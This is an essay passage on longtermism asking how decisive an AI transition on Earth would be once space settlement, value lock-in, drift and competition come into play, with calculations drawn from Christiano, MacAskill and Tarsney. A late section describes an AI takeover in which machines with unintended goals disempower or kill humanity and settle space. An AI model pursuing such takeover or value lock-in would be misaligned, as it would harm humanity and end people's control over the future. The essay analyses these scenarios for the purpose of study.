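The third end point is close to universal lock-in, and Hanson dismisses it as "crazy hard". If he is right, a power that won control of Earth would probably rule only our solar system and leave the rest of the galaxy empty, rather than spread its values through it.

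Hanson considers a final catastrophe unlikely because Earth has half a billion years to recover. A reader objected that the ban would then have to hold for that whole time. For the ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, the yearly chance of a successful escape would have to stay below about one in five billion. Hanson has also doubted that AI would make values so stable. But a government could abandon most of its founders' values and still keep the ban, especially if machines enforced it and every faction feared what colonists might become.

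That fear, which the earlier post gives as a possible motive, makes sense only if the government could not rely on its own colonists. A ruler who expected distance to change their values would have reason to keep everyone at home, while one who trusted probes to carry fixed values would have reason to launch early. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the best way to prevent escape is to get everywhere first and leave "police probes" that stop anyone else from settling. Either policy could produce universal lock-in as defined here, since one value system would hold across everything the civilization settled, whether that was a single star system or perhaps billions of galaxies.

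### What waiting costs

A civilization as a whole has little reason to hurry. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in an online exchange that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. Ord's figures for the galaxies that become unreachable imply a loss about a fifth as large. At Christiano's rate, waiting a century would lose one ten-millionth of the future's value. If a century of thought raised the chance of an excellent future by even one percentage point, the gain would be about 100,000 times the loss from waiting.

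This leaves out the risk of dying while waiting. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying civilization for good. That is one in a million per year, a thousand times Christiano's figure. But Ord's estimate applies to people as vulnerable as they are now. Machines with their own power supplies could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, so this risk should fall sharply, though the danger of war or tyranny might not.

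Waiting can be ruinous for a single group. In the example of the company, the republic and the church, civilization would lose about five billionths of its future by waiting five years, at Christiano's rate, but the church would lose its entire share if the company did not wait too. So everyone might prefer a long period of reflection and still prepare to launch as soon as possible.

Christiano thought speed would matter at first mainly for claiming nearby stars under a first-come, first-served rule, and expected the world to replace that rule before settlement began. Christiano's best guess was that people would quickly agree not to penalize those who were slow to decide, who could then take years or decades to choose what to do with their shares. But Christiano did not consider even this outcome very likely. The other participant in the exchange argued that any discussion that relied on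 biological humans might take longer than preparing the fastest possible launch. Christiano agreed that even ten years for reflection might be unrealistic.

A temporary ban on settling space would protect everyone's share of it. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests delaying both settlement and the large-scale use of resources in space, partly because a country that seized the solar system's energy could outgrow all others without fighting. Sandberg said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people may want to agree on some things for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* says that a system of government able to prevent galactic disasters may have to be in place before the first ships leave.

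Any ban on launches needs someone who can stop them, and whoever can do that might refuse to lift the ban. The ban would be easiest to enforce before anyone had a Dyson swarm, because a violator with a finished swarm and a stock of probes could launch them toward every star in the galaxy within a day.

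## How decisive an AI transition on Earth would then be

While everyone lives on or near one planet, a small group can affect the whole of civilization, even if it can't stop anyone from leaving. MacAskill makes this argument under the heading "Living on a Single Planet" in his paper on the hinge of history, which asks when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. He gives three reasons why such a period might be unusually influential. One disaster could destroy everything. Civilization is small, so any one person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. And almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else immediately, which light lag will make impossible once people live around different stars.

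A reformer who wins over a million people today has persuaded about one person in 8,000. If people settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's star systems, with a population the size of Earth's in each, a million converts would be about one person in 800 billion, and most other people would not hear of the reform for tens of thousands of years.

MacAskill thinks the argument should substantially raise anyone's estimate of how influential the present is, but he doubts that living on many planets would make civilization much safer. He puts the yearly risk from an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million, and thinks people would probably survive even a major impact. The greater dangers, such as a hostile superintelligence or permanent totalitarian rule, could take over two planetary systems almost as easily as one. He also thinks people may stay close together for a very long time.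 Growth in the richest countries seemed to be slowing, so he thought people might remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and mainly within the solar system for considerably longer. If that period lasted 10,000 years, this century would be one of a hundred with the same advantages.

Another, more general reason for his doubt was that later people will know more. An altruist in 1600 with great power over the future might have used it to entrench slavery and the persecution of heretics, which seemed right to most people then. If people today are making equally serious mistakes, they might do better to invest their money and leave it to wiser successors. But this works only if the successors still have a choice, and they won't if an AI transition has locked in somebody's values.

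By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had been sceptical because living at a crucial moment would be a remarkable coincidence and because the pace of progress had been steady for a century. He had since been informally comparing such general arguments with detailed reasoning about particular technologies and events, and he thought the detailed reasoning had done better on the COVID-19 pandemic, solar power and AI. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, though he noted that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, did not share many of his views. The next five to ten years also seemed special to him because AI can grow from a tiny part of the economy into a large one only once.

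If space settlement could follow soon after advanced AI, as MacAskill now thinks, people may not stay close together for thousands of years after all. His doubt that living on many planets would make humanity safer still stands, but it concerns only the risk of disaster and doesn't affect the arguments from size and communication.

In the Forethought essay, he estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which gives a rough idea of how much he now thinks is at stake. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and an observer today gives each an even chance. If this century's events removed a third of the variance, the observer would end the century putting the chance of an excellent future at either about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent, depending on how those events had gone. The century would be very important but would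 still leave a great deal undecided.

The speed of light therefore makes an AI transition on Earth less important in one way, because whoever wins there will find lasting control harder. But it also makes the transition more important, because the years before the ships leave are the last in which a single law, treaty or argument can quickly reach everyone.

### A million independent colonies

If the colonies' values diverge, the transition on Earth matters less in some cases but not in others. Two invented examples illustrate both possibilities.

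Suppose settlers found a million colonies of equal size, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of turning out well. Nobody can predict how any particular colony will turn out, but the number that turn out well will almost certainly be between 298,000 and 302,000. If something in the AI transition raises the probability to 0.4 in every colony, about 400,000 will turn out well, a third more than before. The colonies will still diverge, but the change will do as much good as founding about 333,000 more colonies at the old probability.

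By MacAskill's measure, independence even makes the transition more decisive here. Suppose the transition could leave each colony's probability of being good at either 0.3 or 0.4, with equal chances. Before the transition, an observer doesn't know whether to expect 300,000 good colonies or 400,000. Afterwards, each colony's outcome is as uncertain as before, but the total is nearly certain because only small random variation remains. The transition has therefore removed more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the total.

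All of this assumes that events on Earth can change the odds of a good outcome in every colony, which they could do through anything the colonies all inherit. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, and that a handful of AI companies currently determine how those systems use their discretion. If the AI advisers in every colony descended from the same few systems, a tendency in those systems to overlook the interests of weaker parties would spread to every colony. That tendency could make good outcomes rarer without dictating any colony's values.

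The inference would be correct if the odds depended only on what happened after the settlers arrived. If local conditions or competition brought every colony's probability back to 0.3, whatever had happened on Earth, the AI transition would have had no lasting effect.

### Influence that fades

The odds might also return to their old level gradually. If the transition's influence on the colonies' values halves every 10,000 years, and the civilization produces the same amount of value each year for a billion years, the total influence equals about 14,400 years (10,000 / ln 2) at full strength. That is about 0.0014 per cent of what the total would have been if the influence had never faded.

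But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the influence never fades, perhaps because values can be copied exactly, the expected influence is just over 10 per cent of full influence. Almost all of it comes from the cases in which values persist. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of drift should still consider the transition about 7,000 times as important as drift alone would make it. The fading influence would contribute more only if the chance of exact persistence were below about one in 70,000.

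History is little help in estimating that chance. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. Assadi calls the passage prophetic, but the institutions are still less than 250 years old. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might yet influence the very distant future. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on the founders' liberal ideas, their influence could become permanent when it would otherwise have faded.

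A civilization that is settling space also grows. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how long an effect must last to be worth pursuing when the civilization it affects is growing. In his example, a donor can spend a million dollars either on a health programme in poor countries that produces about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on work that slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilization will exist in a thousand years. From then on, that civilization would spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star would support 300 million people.

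The benefit lasts until some event makes the original success or failure irrelevant. A war might destroy the civilization that the donor helped to save. Or, if people had died out, aliens might have filled the gap eventually. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the donor's long-term option is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

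where p is the increase in the chance that the civilization exists, E is the value produced on Earth each year, S is the value produced around each settled star each year, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The settled region is a sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed, so within the galaxy n(t) grows with the cube of time.

Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers that are unfavourable to the long-term option. The value of p, for instance, is two in 100 trillion. This assumes that if all of humanity worked only on improving its chance of survival for a thousand years, that chance would rise by one percentage point. The table gives the results as multiples of the value of the health programme. In the last column, civilization never leaves the solar system.

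| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Time until an even chance of cancellation | Value if civilization spreads | Value if it stays near the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

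If the chance of a cancelling event falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the long-term option becomes 10,000 times as valuable in a spreading civilization, because the effect lasts ten times as long and by then there are about a thousand times as many stars for it to act on. The long-term option becomes more valuable than the health programme once the effect has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years. Without settlement, the effect would need an even chance of lasting 58 million years.

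Growth makes fading influence worth far more in absolute terms, but far less as a share of what full influence would be worth. If influence halves every 10,000 years, Tarsney's formula makes the long-term option worth about 14 times the health programme when civilization spreads, but only about a 6,000th of it when civilization stays near the Sun. The share falls because most of the value in a growing civilization comes late. If value per year grew with the cube of time for a billion years, half the total would arise in the last 160 million years, and influence that halved every 10,000 years would be worth about a billionth of a billionth of full influence. Even a tiny chance that the influence never faded would then account for most of its expected value.

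Tarsney cautions that, on some plausible assumptions, the case for the long-term option depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance that the rate is as low as one in 100 million would by itself be worth about 450 health programmes. Some people accept such arithmetic, while others take it as proof that maximizing expected value has gone wrong. The 10 per cent chance of exact persistence does not raise this problem, but a one-in-a-trillion chance would.

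Tarsney's example concerns survival, but the model also applies to attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. A government that determined how an AI transition went might have far more effect than one donor. Suppose the difference between good and bad values is worth as much as the difference between a civilization and none. If the government raised the probability of good values by one percentage point, every figure in the table would then be 500 billion times larger. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, the result would be worth about 170 million health programmes. Influence that faded within a few thousand years would affect a negligible share of the future, but its value would still be enormous by ordinary standards.

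Light lag makes it harder for one event to end the founders' values in every colony at once. But if each line of colonies, traced back to Earth, independently had the same yearly chance of losing those values, the expected loss would be the same. The formula would then give the average share of colonies that still had the values, instead of the chance that all of them did.

An AI transition also makes a difference only for as long as things would have gone differently without it. Suppose it gives every colony a ban on torture that holds for a million years. If the colonies would otherwise have adopted the same ban after 500 years, the transition has made a difference for only those 500 years. The transition is therefore less decisive if careful reflection would lead all colonies to the same moral conclusions, however firmly it fixes their values.

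### If nothing locks in

Karnofsky's "most important century" series, published on Cold Takes, rests partly on the possibility of a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. It also claims that people will stop being the main force in world events this century, and that this is their last chance to shape how that happens. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues that even if that stability never came, the handover from people to something very unlike them would still happen only once, and public discussion would still badly neglect it.

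Karnofsky thinks stability is possible, because technology could remove most of the causes of past change. He is less sure that technology would end competition between societies, since governments could still attack one another. He identifies this as the point of Hanson's critique, which he understands to imply that the population will grow until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time just to survive.

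This critique is a weaker objection to the importance of the century than it may seem. A world of endless competition could still be predictable, since selection favours creatures that behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible, according to Hanson's *On Evolved Values*. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they chose, competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, aggressive and hard-working beings, or the future might stay truly open, perhaps because somebody deliberately kept it so. If each future is equally likely today and this century determines which one happens, even the choice of an open future would be among the most important events of all time.

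This reasoning is weakest in assuming that this century could settle the matter in favour of openness. Karnofsky himself points out that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, while one that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it permanent. To last for billions of years, openness would need protection against every later attempt to end it, which is itself a kind of lock-in.

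The same asymmetry can preserve influence that would otherwise fade. Suppose again that the transition's influence halves every 10,000 years, but that each colony also has a 1 per cent chance per century of fixing its values permanently. On average, about 59 per cent of the original influence would then become permanent, because most colonies would fix their values before they had drifted far. If the chance were only 1 per cent per 10,000 years, about 1.4 per cent would become permanent, a thousand times as much as under drift alone. These colonies would end up with many different values, none chosen on Earth, but the transition would still have influenced them. Competition could undo this if colonies with fixed values lost territory to more adaptable neighbours.

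### What each view implies

If distance makes values diverge, nobody can use an AI transition to choose how the colonies will live a million years later. People can still affect the range of starting points and the odds of a good outcome. They may also determine whether there are any colonies, since rulers who expect divergence have reason to forbid settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a single lasting failure of control could outweigh every success, and that more colonies would mean more chances of failure. A reader replied that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asked what sort of tyranny could permanently reduce that number to zero.

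If competition decides the outcome, the effect of the transition depends on how much the competitors' values slow them down. If Shulman is right that caring about happiness barely slows the Eudaimonians, an AI transition that put more people like them in charge would have a lasting effect. If it slows them a lot, the winners will be much the same whoever launches first, unless somebody restrains competition before the settlers disperse. Waiting is dangerous because, as Assadi notes, competition can change what the competitors want, so people who ended the race later might choose a future that it had already shaped.

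*AGI and Lock-in* argues that many different values can be made stable. If that is right, and probes can carry fixed values anywhere, the transition could decide nearly everything. The decisive moment would come when somebody fixed the probes' values. That could be decades after advanced AI arrives, or within months if the first power to take control was in a hurry.

Under universal lock-in, a group that fails to win control may get nothing. But if defence dominance lets the first settlers keep what they reach, a group that increases its share of the Milky Way by one percentage point gains about a billion stars and can hold them indefinitely. Small changes in wealth, launch dates or the rules of allocation would then matter in proportion to their size, and people with little chance of ruling the world could still affect the outcome.

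After an AI takeover, machines with goals nobody intended to give them would launch the missions to other stars. According to the Forethought essay, such an AI can be expected to keep building a growing civilization after disempowering or killing humanity. If its values could be copied exactly, they would prevail everywhere it reached. If its colonies' values drifted apart, they would start from the AI's goals rather than human ones, and drift would have no tendency to bring them closer to human values. If competition were intense enough, the settlers at the frontier might be much the same whether people or machines had sent them. If first settlers keep their stars, any people who had left before the takeover might hold on to a few.

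A takeover therefore changes who settles space more than whether anyone does. MacAskill thinks the same is largely true of human extinction. If most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization on Earth. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of space. On those figures, human extinction would leave this part of space empty only about a quarter of the time. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future must therefore judge that the machines' civilization would be worse than a human one. Most people would readily make that judgment, but they can then hardly reject comparisons between futures led by different groups of people as hopelessly speculative.

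### Whether variety has worth of its own

The calculations so far have assumed that value adds up, so that two good colonies are worth twice as much as one. Tarsney assumes this too, counting the total welfare that a civilization's resources can support. Crawford and others who hope for different experiments in living may value a galaxy partly for its variety, and for them an AI transition would be decisive for another reason.

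Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of good society, and each of the million independent colonies that turns out well belongs to one of these kinds at random. The alternative is a single power that imposes one kind of society on every colony and has the same chance of choosing well. The last column of the table takes a middle position, in which each kind of good society is worth the square root of the number of colonies that have it, so four colonies of the same kind are worth only twice as much as one.

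| Arrangement | Good colonies, on average | Chance that none is good | Kinds of good society, on average | Value if repeats count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent colonies, 30% chance each | 300,000 | Practically zero | 1,000 | 17,300 |
| Independent colonies, 40% chance each | 400,000 | Practically zero | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| One system everywhere, 30% chance | 300,000 | 70% | 0.3 | 300 |
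| One system everywhere, 40% chance | 400,000 | 60% | 0.4 | 400 |

If value adds up, independence and central control are equally good on average, and only the odds matter. A person who cared only about the number of kinds of good society would gain nothing from better odds among independent colonies, because all 1,000 kinds would exist anyway. That person would care only whether the transition put one power in charge of all the launches. On the middle position, better odds add about 15 per cent to the value of the independent colonies, while imposing one system removes about 98 per cent of it.

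The table counts a colony that turns out badly as worth nothing, but it could be much worse than nothing. If a good colony is worth 1 and a bad one minus 1, a million colonies that each have a 30 per cent chance of turning out well have an expected total value of minus 400,000, and variety does little to help the people in the 700,000 bad ones. The total is positive only if each colony's chance of turning out well is above 50 per cent. Someone who wanted variety would then also want a way to rule out the worst societies.

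Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe, since no distant government could easily keep order in a galaxy of freely chosen societies. Its title alludes to Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. Watchers with an equally short list of duties could stop colonies from attacking one another, or from torturing their own people if the founders added that rule, while leaving them free to differ in everything else. The founders would have to agree on the list before the probes left, and the watchers would have to keep to it for as long as the colonies lasted.
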